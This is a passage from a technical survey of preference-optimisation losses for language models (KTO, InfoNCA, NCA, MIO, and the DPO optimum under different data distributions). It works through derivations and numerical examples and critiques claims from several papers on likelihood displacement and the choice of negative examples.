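Sampling new responses during training is slow, so KTO estimates the KL divergence z₀ from the examples already in the batch. It shifts the responses by one place, so that each prompt is paired with the response to a different prompt, and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. It replaces a negative average with zero because a KL divergence cannot be negative. All examples in the batch share the result. The matched pairs would give a poor estimate because people often picked those responses for being unusually good or bad, which makes their log-ratios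 extreme. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the estimate as biased but convenient. Leaving z₀ out lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* justifies the reference point z₀, a KL term, by arguing that if the policy raises a desirable response's log-ratio bluntly, z₀ rises too and no progress is made. But KTO does not pass gradients through z₀, so a rise in z₀ produces no gradient that lowers any response's probability. It only moves each example to a different point on the loss curve, which changes the size of that example's gradient at the next step.

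λ_D and λ_U handle unbalanced data. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, the advice is to keep λ_D·n_D / (λ_U·n_U) between 1 and 1.5. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D goes to between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more, a ratio below 1 may work better. Ethayarajh and colleagues threw away 90% of the desirable examples, set λ_D to 13.33, and still got better results from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model than DPO did with all the pairs.

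KTO is still used where labels are naturally binary. *Step-KTO* (2025) extends it to feedback on individual steps of a mathematical solution, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for code.

### What a shared prompt was doing

Under the optimal policy, β times a response's log-ratio equals its reward minus β log Z(x), where Z(x) is an intractable sum that differs from prompt to prompt. In DPO's derivation, this term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. It doesn't cancel in KTO, which scores each response singly.

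If a good answer has reward 1 and a bad one 0, with β = 1, and the reference model gives a good answer 90% of the time on an easy question and 10% of the time on a hard one, then under the optimal policy the log-ratios of the good and bad answers are 0.07 and −0.93 on the easy question, and 0.84 and −0.16 on the hard one. DPO uses only the difference between the two log-ratios, which is exactly 1 on both questions. KTO compares all four log-ratios with one z₀, so it keeps pushing up the good answer to the easy question even after the policy has reached the optimum.

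Labels also become harder to interpret. The best answer a model can give to a very hard question may still get a thumbs-down. In a pair, that answer might beat a worse one, but KTO can only lower its probability.

To test whether KTO needs paired data, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on OpenAssistant, a public set of rated conversations, keeping only one response per prompt. This removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the SFT targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. With intervals of about ±3.6 points, these results show that KTO kept up with DPO but not that it was better. The test also leaves part of the question open, because the labels still came from comparing answers to the same prompt, so a good answer to a hard question could still count as desirable.

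Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles disagreement between labellers better than DPO. If 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the optimal DPO policy can still write B more often, provided the reference model favored B strongly enough. With β = 0.1, the reference model must have been more than 1.5¹⁰ (about 58) times as likely to write B as A. KTO's update raises A relative to B, but so does DPO's when it starts from the reference model. The theorem compares DPO's optimal policy with the direction of KTO's initial update. The paper recommends KTO for binary or unbalanced labels, and suggests considering DPO for pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

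### InfoNCA: picking one response out of several

Ratings are more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives two losses that use ratings from noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which fits a probability model by training it to tell real samples from noise.

Let π* be the optimal policy from DPO's derivation, π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/α) / Z(x), with a separate constant α in place of β. A small α concentrates π* on the best responses. Imagine drawing one response from π* and K − 1 from the reference model, then shuffling them. If response i was the one from π*, the probability of the whole set is

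π*(yᵢ|x) · (product of π_ref over the other responses) = [π*(yᵢ|x) / π_ref(yᵢ|x)] · (product of π_ref over all K)

The last factor is the same for every i. So is Z(x), which sits inside π*. Both cancel in Bayes' rule, and the probability that response i came from π* is

exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

This is a softmax over the ratings. The policy implies an answer to the same puzzle, with its implicit reward s (β times the log-ratio) in place of r/α. The first loss, InfoNCA, trains the policy's answer to match the one from the ratings:

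loss = −Σᵢ [softmax of r/α]ᵢ · log [softmax of s]ᵢ

Nobody can sample from π*, so the derivation assumes that all K responses come from the reference model and reweights them by exp(r/α). Public datasets usually violate this assumption. UltraFeedback, the dataset used in these experiments, has four responses per prompt from a variety of models.

With ratings of 9, 8, 6 and 3 and α = 1, the target probabilities are 0.704, 0.259, 0.035 and 0.002. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so each response gets a probability of 0.25. The loss pushes each response's implicit reward up or down in proportion to the target minus the policy's probability. The first response's reward is pushed up with weight 0.454 and the second's with only 0.009, while the last two are pushed down with weights 0.215 and 0.248. As α shrinks, the targets approach 1, 0, 0 and 0, and every response but the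 best is pushed down, including the second-best.

DPO is the case with two responses and α close to zero. The targets are then 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, and the loss becomes

−log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) ] = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

With two responses and a larger α, InfoNCA is the label-smoothed DPO of the previous section, with ε = σ(−(r⁺ − r⁻)/α). The smoothing depends on the gap between the two ratings, so close ratings give a soft label and distant ones a nearly hard label.

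### NCA: judging each response alone

InfoNCA inherits DPO's indifference to absolute levels, because adding the same amount to every implicit reward leaves a softmax unchanged. Chen and colleagues observed that the probability of the best response fell during training under both losses. Their second loss, NCA, comes from a different puzzle. A fair coin decides whether a single response comes from π* or from the reference model. The probability that it came from π* is

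π*(y|x) / [π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)] = σ( log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) )

No other response appears in this formula, so nothing cancels and the log-ratio's actual value matters. Putting the policy's implicit reward in place of the log-ratio and training the classifier as usual gives

loss = −Σᵢ { [softmax of r/α]ᵢ · log σ(sᵢ) + (1/K) · log σ(−sᵢ) }

The first term raises every response in proportion to its target, and the second lowers every response equally. For a preference pair with α close to zero, this becomes

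loss = −log σ(s⁺) − ½ log σ(−s⁺) − ½ log σ(−s⁻)

The loss always pushes the rejected response down, with weight ½σ(s⁻), which shrinks as the response becomes less probable. It pushes the chosen response up with weight 1 − 1.5σ(s⁺), which reaches zero at s⁺ = log 2 and then turns negative, so the push reverses. The threshold is log 2 because, if the reference model could write only these two responses, each half the time, the ideal policy would never write the rejected one and would write the chosen one twice as often. With β = 0.1, the log-ratio at that threshold is 6.9, so the chosen response can become about 1,000 times as probable as under the reference model before the push reverses.

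The table covers the running example, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, and the variant in which both responses have lost probability. It uses β = 0.1 and, for KTO, z₀ = 0 and equal weights. All pushes omit a common factor of β.

| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | Loss | Upward push on chosen | Downward push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −3 | DPO | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| | KTO | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| | NCA | 0.175 | 0.213 |
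| −5, −10 | DPO | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| | KTO | 0.235 | 0.197 |
| | NCA | 0.434 | 0.134 |

DPO applies the same pushes in both cases. When the chosen response has lost probability, NCA more than doubles the upward push on it and weakens the downward push on the rejected response. This counteracts the fall but does not rule it out, because all responses share the model's parameters, so an update on one pair can lower the probability of the chosen response in another.

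Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the probability of the chosen responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO. To test reasoning, they trained models on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for mathematics, coding and logic. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 24.5% across eight benchmarks before preference training, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. The larger Mixtral 8×7B averaged 56.3% before preference training, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA.

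They attribute the gap to the chosen response's probability, which is plausible for mathematics, where the chosen response is often the right answer. But they ran both losses at β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, and a given β restrains the policy differently in each loss. They also did not test DPO with an imitation term, which is another way to keep the chosen response's probability up. For general chat, they suggest that DPO may suit the data better, because the preferred answer is often just the better of two and not worth copying closely.

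NCA still needs its reference model. Removing the reference model lowered NCA's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, from 7.52 to 5.82, and lowered InfoNCA's from 7.63 to 4.65. Adding an imitation term then raised the scores to 6.88 for NCA and 7.15 for InfoNCA.

### The mutual-information reading, and MIO

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, reached similar formulas by another route. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. It is hard to compute, but the Donsker-Varadhan formula gives a lower bound using any scoring function T:

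mutual information ≥ average of T over true pairs − log( average of exp(T) over unrelated pairs )

Lv and colleagues describe preference training as maximising the mutual information between the policy and an ideal model that generates chosen responses, while minimising it with a model that generates rejected ones. With one chosen and one rejected response, their version of the bound becomes log σ(T⁺ − T⁻). If T is the implicit reward, maximising this expression minimises the DPO loss. They interpret RLHF's reinforcement learning stage as approximating the same bound.

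The resemblance to contrastive learning is real, but the link to mutual information is doubtful. The bound needs unrelated pairs, such as a prompt with an answer to another prompt. KTO uses pairs like these to estimate z₀, but Lv and colleagues' negatives answer the same prompt as the positives. They calculate that the best T is then the log ratio of a response's probability under the chosen-response model to its probability under an equal mix of the chosen and rejected models. This T separates good answers from bad ones but does not measure how much a prompt reveals about its answer. The policy also appears only inside T, not in the distributions that supply the pairs, so training improves an estimate of a fixed quantity without increasing the quantity itself.

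The step that replaces T with DPO's score also has a gap. Lv and colleagues write the ideal model as the reference model reweighted by exp(c · r), and find that T equals the log-ratio, plus a term for the prompt, times 1 − cβ. In DPO's derivation c is 1/β, which makes this factor zero. A more general objection to such readings comes from *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues), which argues that InfoNCE, the contrastive loss behind InfoNCA, is not a valid estimator of mutual information.

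Lv and colleagues then replace the Donsker-Varadhan bound with one based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which they expect to be more stable. The result is Mutual Information Optimization (MIO):

loss = log(1 + π_ref(y⁺|x)/π(y⁺|x)) + ½ log(1 + π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) + ½ log(1 + π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))

Since −log σ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), these three terms equal those of pairwise NCA with β = 1. β reappears in the MIO loss later in the paper, which makes the two losses identical for every β.

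Even so, Lv and colleagues list NCA as a separate baseline. MIO scores 40.2% on GSM8K and NCA 37.7%. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, they score 24.8% and 18.5%. Because the two losses are the same, these differences must come from the settings, the implementation or chance. Lv and colleagues tried β values of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.15 for NCA, so a different β may explain part of the gap. In their training curves for a Mistral model, the chosen responses' implicit rewards rose, while under DPO they fell, which adds support for NCA. The paper reappeared at the ICML 2026 conference as *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*, with the same central claims in its abstract.

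### Can preference training add abilities?

One of those claims is that preference training can only amplify abilities that the base model already has. Lv and colleagues define a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by positive numbers, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero.

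The argument is valid but rules out almost nothing. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so by this definition it can already produce every correct proof that fits in its context window, and so can a model with random weights. A more useful definition would require the right answer to turn up in a reasonable number of attempts. Preference training can greatly change how often it does. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer one time in a million, the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and so gives it about 2% of the time.

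Lv and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for experiments by Yue and colleagues, which found that models trained with reinforcement learning mostly produce reasoning paths that the base model already samples. Those experiments measured what appears in a limited number of samples. The theorem would still hold if the experiments had found the opposite, so it cannot explain their results.

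### Does one negative make DPO unstable?

Lv and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradients are unstable with a single negative per prompt. They treat DPO as an instance of the Donsker-Varadhan bound, and earlier work had found that estimates from this bound vary widely when there are few negatives. Their direct evidence is a test in which a small network estimated the mutual information between two correlated Gaussian variables, using one negative at a time. The gradients varied much more with the Donsker-Varadhan bound than with the Jensen-Shannon bound.

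There is reason to doubt that this result transfers to DPO on text, where it was not measured. The bound becomes erratic because a few huge values of exp(T) can dominate its average. With one chosen and one rejected response, however, DPO's weight on each log-probability's gradient always lies between 0 and β, and NCA's weights have the same upper limit. Gradients can still vary from pair to pair because the responses differ, but that affects both losses. Showing that the number of negatives causes the problem would require comparing a language model's gradient variance with one negative and with several.

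### What more negatives buy

Chen and colleagues tested how the number of responses affects answer quality by keeping the best response to each UltraFeedback prompt and training with one, two or three of the others. Going from one to three raised InfoNCA's MT-Bench score from 7.38 to 7.63 and its win rate on AlpacaEval, an earlier version of AlpacaEval 2, from 90.7% to 92.4%. NCA gained less, from 7.32 to 7.52 on MT-Bench and from 89.9% to 90.3% on AlpacaEval. The gains are small, and some of the benefit may come from extra training, because runs with four responses process twice as much text per prompt as runs with two.

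"Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards" credits the improvement to using all the information in the ratings, but its default α of 0.01 suggests that most of the improvement came from the extra negatives. On the paper's 0-to-10 scale, a response rated half a point higher than another gets e⁵⁰ times the weight in the softmax. The best response then takes practically all the target probability, and the loss hardly uses the other ratings.

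Training with DPO on more pairs from the same four responses had mixed results. Pairing the best response with each of the other three scored 7.22 on MT-Bench, below the 7.34 of ordinary DPO, which pairs it with one of the three at random. The three-pair version did better on AlpacaEval (91.6% against 90.6%), and people preferred its responses to ordinary DPO's 58.1% of the time, compared with 56.9% for InfoNCA's responses against ordinary DPO's. Using all six possible pairs did no better than ordinary DPO overall. It also trains the model to prefer the third-best response to the worst, which can raise the probability of a poor response.

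The usual way to give DPO several negatives is to put one chosen response and N rejected ones into a single softmax. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this loss from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, and applies it to models that handle images and text. The loss is InfoNCA with α close to zero, and with N = 1 it is DPO. S-DPO trains a language model for recommendation with the same loss. According to *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025), the positive in S-DPO is an item the user chose, and the negatives are a sample of items with no recorded interaction. Such negatives take almost no effort to collect, but some may be items the user would have liked.

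In this loss, each negative gets a downward push equal to its share of the softmax, so the negatives that score closest to the chosen response get the largest pushes. If there are many easy negatives, their combined push can still be larger. Suppose the chosen response and one borderline negative both have an implicit reward of 1, and fourteen easy negatives have −1. The borderline negative gets a push of 0.26, about half what it would get as the only negative, while the easy ones together get 0.49. *DynamicPO* (2026) identifies this problem in recommendation models. Training keeps widening gaps that are already wide, the rare borderline cases get too little of the gradient, and the model's performance can collapse.

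## How the chosen and rejected distributions set the training target

A gradient describes how one pair changes the policy in one step. For DPO, the policy that training leads to can also be calculated. Given unlimited pairs that cover every response, and a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution, exactly one policy minimises the loss. That policy depends on how the developer builds the pairs.

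### From pairs to an optimum

Suppose that for each prompt the chosen response comes from one distribution, π_w, and the rejected response from another, π_l. A developer who uses a strong model's answers as chosen responses and a weak model's as rejected ones, without checking which answer in each pair is better, builds pairs this way. Pan and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

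π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum over all responses. The theorem assumes that the two draws are independent. Once the prompt is fixed, the chosen response must carry no information about which rejected response it was paired with.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, give a short argument for the case where the chosen responses come from the reference model, and it works just as well for any π_w. Take two different responses, y₁ and y₂. Because the draws are independent, the pair turns up with y₁ chosen with probability π_w(y₁) · π_l(y₂), and with y₂ chosen with probability π_w(y₂) · π_l(y₁). The log of the odds that y₁ is the chosen one is therefore

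log [π_w(y₁)/π_l(y₁)] − log [π_w(y₂)/π_l(y₂)]

The DPO loss is the usual loss for a classifier that predicts which of two responses is the chosen one, with the margin as its predicted log-odds. The loss is lowest when the predicted log-odds equal the actual log-odds. This holds for every pair if β times each response's log-ratio equals log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant. Solving for π gives the formula.

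Pan and colleagues also show that this policy is the optimum of the RLHF objective when the reward is log(π_w/π_l). That reward measures how much more likely a response is under the chosen distribution than under the rejected one, so it tracks quality only to the extent that the two distributions differ in quality rather than in other ways.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) state the more general rule in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. At DPO's optimum, the ratio of two responses' probabilities equals their ratio under the reference model times the 1/β power of the odds that the first is preferred to the second in the data. They prove that a family of other penalties has the same optimum. The choice of penalty therefore doesn't change the target, but it does change how strongly each pair counts during training, which matters because real training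 often stops short of the optimum.

### The same chosen responses with different negatives

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which a judge would rate 10, 5 and 0. The reference model generates them with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the chosen responses are distributed over them with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and β is 1.

If the rejected responses follow (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the ratios π_w/π_l are 2, 1 and 0.25. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.0, 0.3 and 0.05, and dividing by their sum, 1.35, gives a target of about (0.741, 0.222, 0.037). Counting pairs gives the same result. A is chosen over C in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs, and C over A in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so the odds are 8 to 1. The odds of A over C are 2.5 to 1 under the reference model, so they are 2.5 × 8 = 20 to 1 under the target.

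If the rejected responses instead follow (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the ratios are 2, 0.5 and 1, and the target is about (0.741, 0.111, 0.148). A's share is unchanged, but C, the worst response, is four times as probable as before and more probable than B, even though the chosen data are the same. C remains probable because it is equally common among the chosen and rejected responses, so the pairs contain no evidence against it.

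Lowering β raises the ratios to a higher power. With the first set of rejected responses, β = 0.5 squares the ratios to 4, 1 and 0.0625, and the target is about (0.865, 0.130, 0.005).

| Distribution | A | B | C | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| Chosen responses | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| Target, β = 1, rejected (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.741 | 0.222 | 0.037 | 8.5 |
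| Target, β = 1, rejected (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.741 | 0.111 | 0.148 | 8.0 |
| Target, β = 0.5, rejected (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.865 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 9.3 |

Pan and colleagues argue from the formula that the rejected responses often matter little. They reason that two rejected distributions that differ only where chosen responses are rare can lead to similar targets, because the ratios stay similar where most of the chosen responses lie. The example partly supports them. A gets the same share in both cases, and at β = 0.1, where the ratios are raised to the tenth power, both targets give A more than 99.9%. But if C is a harmful answer, it matters whether the model writes it 4% or 15% of the time. Chosen responses are also likely to be rare where the answers are bad, so rejected responses can add the most there.

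The formula also helps to explain why losses without a reference model need some other restraint. For CPO's comparison term, the target is proportional to (π_w/π_l)^(1/β) alone. A string of gibberish that is equally rare in both sources has a ratio of 1, the same as B in the first case, so it would be as probable as B. With a reference model, the target for the gibberish is also multiplied by its tiny starting probability.

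### When a judge labels two samples

In the original DPO recipe, both responses come from the same distribution and a judge labels them. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with reward r, the log-odds that y₁ beats y₂ are r(y₁) − r(y₂), and the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), as in DPO's derivation. This optimum doesn't depend on how often each response was sampled, because sampling a response more often adds comparisons that include it but doesn't change the judge's odds in each comparison. If chosen responses are instead drawn from one source and rejected responses independently from another, there is no judge, and the odds depend entirely on how often each source produces each response.

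Pan and colleagues say that the two formulas agree "in certain cases" when the Bradley-Terry model holds. In general they don't, because the judge's choice makes the chosen and rejected responses depend on each other. Suppose both samples come from the reference model in the example, β is 1, and the judge prefers A to B and B to C at odds of 10 to 1, and so A to C at 100 to 1. The probabilities of A, B and C are then about (0.721, 0.226, 0.053) among chosen responses and (0.279, 0.374, 0.347) among rejected ones. With these distributions, the density-ratio formula multiplies the reference model's odds of A over C by about 17, while the true optimum multiplies them by 100. The two distributions show how often each response wins overall but not which responses it beat.

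The theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, which limits what it can explain about ordinary preference datasets. When a reward model picks the best of several samples as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one, the draws are not independent. Pan and colleagues also build pairs from a reward model's rankings in their own experiments on response quality. If the same two responses always receive the same label, the optimal model gives the rejected response zero probability, as with the unanimous preferences that motivated IPO.

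Both formulas rely on the log-odds of a pair being the difference between two numbers, one for each response. Real preferences don't always fit this form. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but prefer B to C 90% of the time. No set of rewards reproduces all three percentages, so training has to compromise, and the compromise depends on which comparisons are common.

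*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyzes how sampling affects the target in IPO, where a response's reward is its average win rate against the sampled opponents. If 80% of the samples are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, the win rates are 59% for A and 81% for B, so B gets the higher reward even though people prefer A to B. If 80% of the samples are A instead, the win rates are 52% for A and 46% for B, so A gets the higher reward. The paper proves that with three or more responses, the choice of samples can put the best response in any position except last for some consistent preference orderings. Sampling cannot change the order if preferences get stronger with distance in the ranking, so that people prefer A to C at least as strongly as they prefer A to B or B to C. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property. The paper's results extend to DPO, so a developer who changes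 which model supplies the samples may also change the target, even with the same judges.

### Do the chosen responses cap the result?

Pan and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO. They point to the case where β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, so π_l cancels π_ref and the optimum is exactly π_w. In the example, the policy would end at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with the same average rating as the chosen data.

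The equality holds only when both conditions are met. If the rejected responses still come from the reference model but β is 0.1, the target is about (0.912, 0.088, 0.000), with an average rating of 9.6 against 7.5 for the chosen responses. The optimum is then proportional to π_w^(1/β) · π_ref^(1 − 1/β). Training therefore moves the policy from the reference model toward the chosen distribution, going past it when β is below 1 and stopping short of it when β is above 1. Pan and colleagues say that common values of β lie between 0.03 and 0.1, which is far below the value of 1 required for their claim to be exact.

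A weaker version of the claim does follow from the formula. A response that appears among the rejected responses but never among the chosen ones has a chosen-to-rejected ratio of zero, so the optimal policy never produces it. The pairs therefore can't directly promote anything better than the best chosen response. But the policy can produce that response more often than the chosen source did, and its average response can be better than the average chosen one. Pan and colleagues say it is unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the ones it was trained to prefer. That may be a good guide in practice, especially as training often stops before the optimum, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

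Good chosen responses don't guarantee a good result either. Suppose the chosen responses still follow (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but the rejected ones follow (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), perhaps because a strong model supplied both. With β at 1, the target is about (0.254, 0.610, 0.136). A loses about half its probability even though it makes up 60% of the chosen responses, because it makes up 80% of the rejected ones. The average rating falls from the reference model's 6.5 to 5.6.

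### Responses missing from the data

The density-ratio formula is undefined for a response that neither source produces. For this case, Pan and colleagues prove separately that a gradient descent step on the DPO loss doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. They conclude that DPO can't promote good answers that are missing from the pairs.

The proof assumes that each response's log-ratio can change independently, as if the policy were a table with a separate entry for every response. Even in a table, the log-ratios aren't fully independent, because probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose a policy stores a separate score for A, B and C, starts with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and trains on a single pair in which A is preferred to B. A step that raises A's score by 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.1 leaves C's score unchanged, but C's probability falls from 0.2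 to 0.195. If B is preferred instead, C's probability rises to 0.203.

In a neural network, the responses also share parameters. For a small learning rate η, one step on a pair changes the log-probability of any response y to the same prompt by about

η · β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇log π(y) · ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y) · ∇log π(y⁻) ]

The products in the brackets are dot products, which measure how much a change that makes one response more probable also raises the probability of the other. A missing response becomes more probable if its dot product with the chosen response is larger than its dot product with the rejected one. For example, a correct answer worded slightly differently from the chosen answer would usually become more probable along with it. The theorem requires the bracket to be zero for every missing response, but nothing in a language model's design ensures this.

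Results from real training also contradict the theorem as stated. Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B with DPO, and the log-probability of the chosen responses fell throughout training in every run. Since DPO works by widening the margin between chosen and rejected responses, the rejected responses must have fallen further, and responses outside the pairs must have gained the probability that both lost. In Pan and colleagues' own experiments, DPO raised a model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to as much as 39.4%, and the model's answers almost certainly did not appear word for word in the training pairs. If responses missing from the pairs kept their probabilities, preference training could not improve answers to new prompts.

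The DPO loss contains no term for a response missing from the training pairs, so any change in that response's probability is a side effect of training on other responses. A proof in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) includes a policy that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one a probability of 0. This policy minimises the DPO loss on that pair, however the other 0.9 is distributed. Real datasets often have just one pair per prompt, so what happens to almost every possible response depends on how the model generalises. Including good responses in the pairs at least means that the loss acts on their probabilities directly.

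Pan and colleagues show, again treating each log-ratio as free, that DPO pushes a response up only if its average chance of beating its opponents is higher than the policy's implicit rewards predict. If a response wins 80% of its labelled comparisons but the policy predicts 90%, training pushes it down, even if the response is good. At the start of training every prediction is 50%, so DPO pushes up any response that wins more than half of its comparisons.

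### An ideal distribution for rejected responses

The density-ratio formula can also run backwards, from the policy a developer wants to the negatives that would produce it. Won and colleagues call the target policy π* and assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model. This is roughly true after SFT on the chosen responses. The rejected responses should then follow

π_l(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_ref(y|x) / π*(y|x) )^β

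Responses that should become less probable appear more often among the ideal negatives than in the reference model's own output, and responses that should become more probable appear less often.

Won and colleagues reach this formula through the differential information distribution, which is the ratio of a new policy to an old one, scaled to sum to one. If an update makes safe sentences more probable, this distribution concentrates on them. Their condition for DPO to recover π* is that the step from the rejected distribution to the reference model has the same differential information as the step from the reference model to the target, up to the exponent β. Under this condition, the pairs set the direction from the rejected responses to the reference model, and training continues in that direction, 1/β times as far on a log scale.

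Methods for choosing response pairs disagree on how different the two responses should be. Some maximise the quality gap to get a strong contrast, while others use responses that differ as little as possible so that the model learns fine distinctions. Won and colleagues argue that the rejected responses should differ from the chosen ones in whatever way the developer wants the policy to change, rather than by as much or as little as possible. Where the target and the reference model agree, the ideal distribution of rejected responses is also proportional to the reference model's. If a large gap includes an unwanted difference, the model would learn that difference too.

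The right amount of contrast also depends on β. Suppose the developer wants the first target in the example, (0.741, 0.222, 0.037), and the chosen responses come from the reference model, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With β = 1, the ideal rejected responses follow about (0.185, 0.222, 0.593), so most of them are the worst response. With β = 0.1, they follow about (0.468, 0.301, 0.231), which is close to the reference model. A small β amplifies the differences between the chosen and rejected distributions, so the two need to differ only slightly.

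That slight tilt is hard to learn from. In the second case, when a pair contains A and C, A is the chosen response only about 55% of the time. Unlimited data would recover the target exactly, but a real dataset with a few pairs per prompt would look almost random. The formula identifies the distribution with the right optimum, but a model might learn faster from a different distribution when data is limited.

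Won and colleagues tested the formula on a synthetic problem with 32 possible responses, a reference model with random scores, and rejected responses drawn from the ideal distribution. DPO converged to the target and got closer to it than SLiC, ORPO, SimPO or Cal-DPO (a DPO variant), even after a search over those methods' settings. This confirms the algebra, but the data satisfied DPO's assumptions by design, so the comparison is weak evidence about which loss works best on text.

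To test this on real text, they trained Mistral 7B on the preference datasets UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, comparing DPO's usual score with one that leaves out the reference model. A separate reward model gave higher ratings to the models trained with the usual score. They interpret this as evidence that the preferences describe a change from the reference model rather than the target itself. But including the reference model in the score also restrains the policy, which alone could explain the result. The datasets were also not built from the ideal distribution, so the experiment doesn't test the formula for rejected responses.

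Their argument that the condition is realistic also has a gap. They claim the condition is equivalent to an ordering in which the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grows substantially from the rejected source to the reference model, and again from the reference model to the target. The proof treats two sets of rewards as nearly the same because both give the labels a probability close to 1. But reward gaps of 10 and 100 both give a probability close to 1, so the two sets can differ greatly.

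The largest practical obstacle, which Won and colleagues acknowledge, is that the ideal negatives depend on the target policy π*, which is unknown. A developer who could sample from π* could simply use SFT on its answers. Won and colleagues suggest approximating the target step by step with strong teacher models. The ideal negatives also depend on where the chosen responses come from. If the chosen responses are drawn from a distribution π_w, the ideal negatives follow π_w · (π_ref/π*)^β, so a distribution of negatives that is ideal when the chosen responses are the model's own can be wrong when they come from a stronger model.

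## Why the chosen response can lose probability

When Won and colleagues trained models with DPO, the loss fell while the chosen responses kept losing probability. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, and say it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses.

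Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, such as rewordings of the same answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

We should expect some displacement after SFT. Suppose the reference model now writes each response exactly as often as the source of the chosen responses does. The average log-ratio of newly sampled chosen responses is then −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero if the policy hasn't changed and negative if it has. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes this argument to later work by Rafailov and colleagues, along with the conclusion that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less probable. "Inevitably" is too strong, because SFT never matches the source exactly and DPO trains directly on the chosen responses in its dataset. But the argument does show that the average log-ratio can fall simply because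 the policy has changed.

### One prompt and one token

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to datasets with many examples or long responses, or to the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether it would happen without most of these factors. They used three models from 2024, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and asked each whether it agreed with a given statement, with a single token as the answer. They trained each model with one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt.

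| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
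| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The second number in each row is the lowest value during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, which makes them separate tokens.

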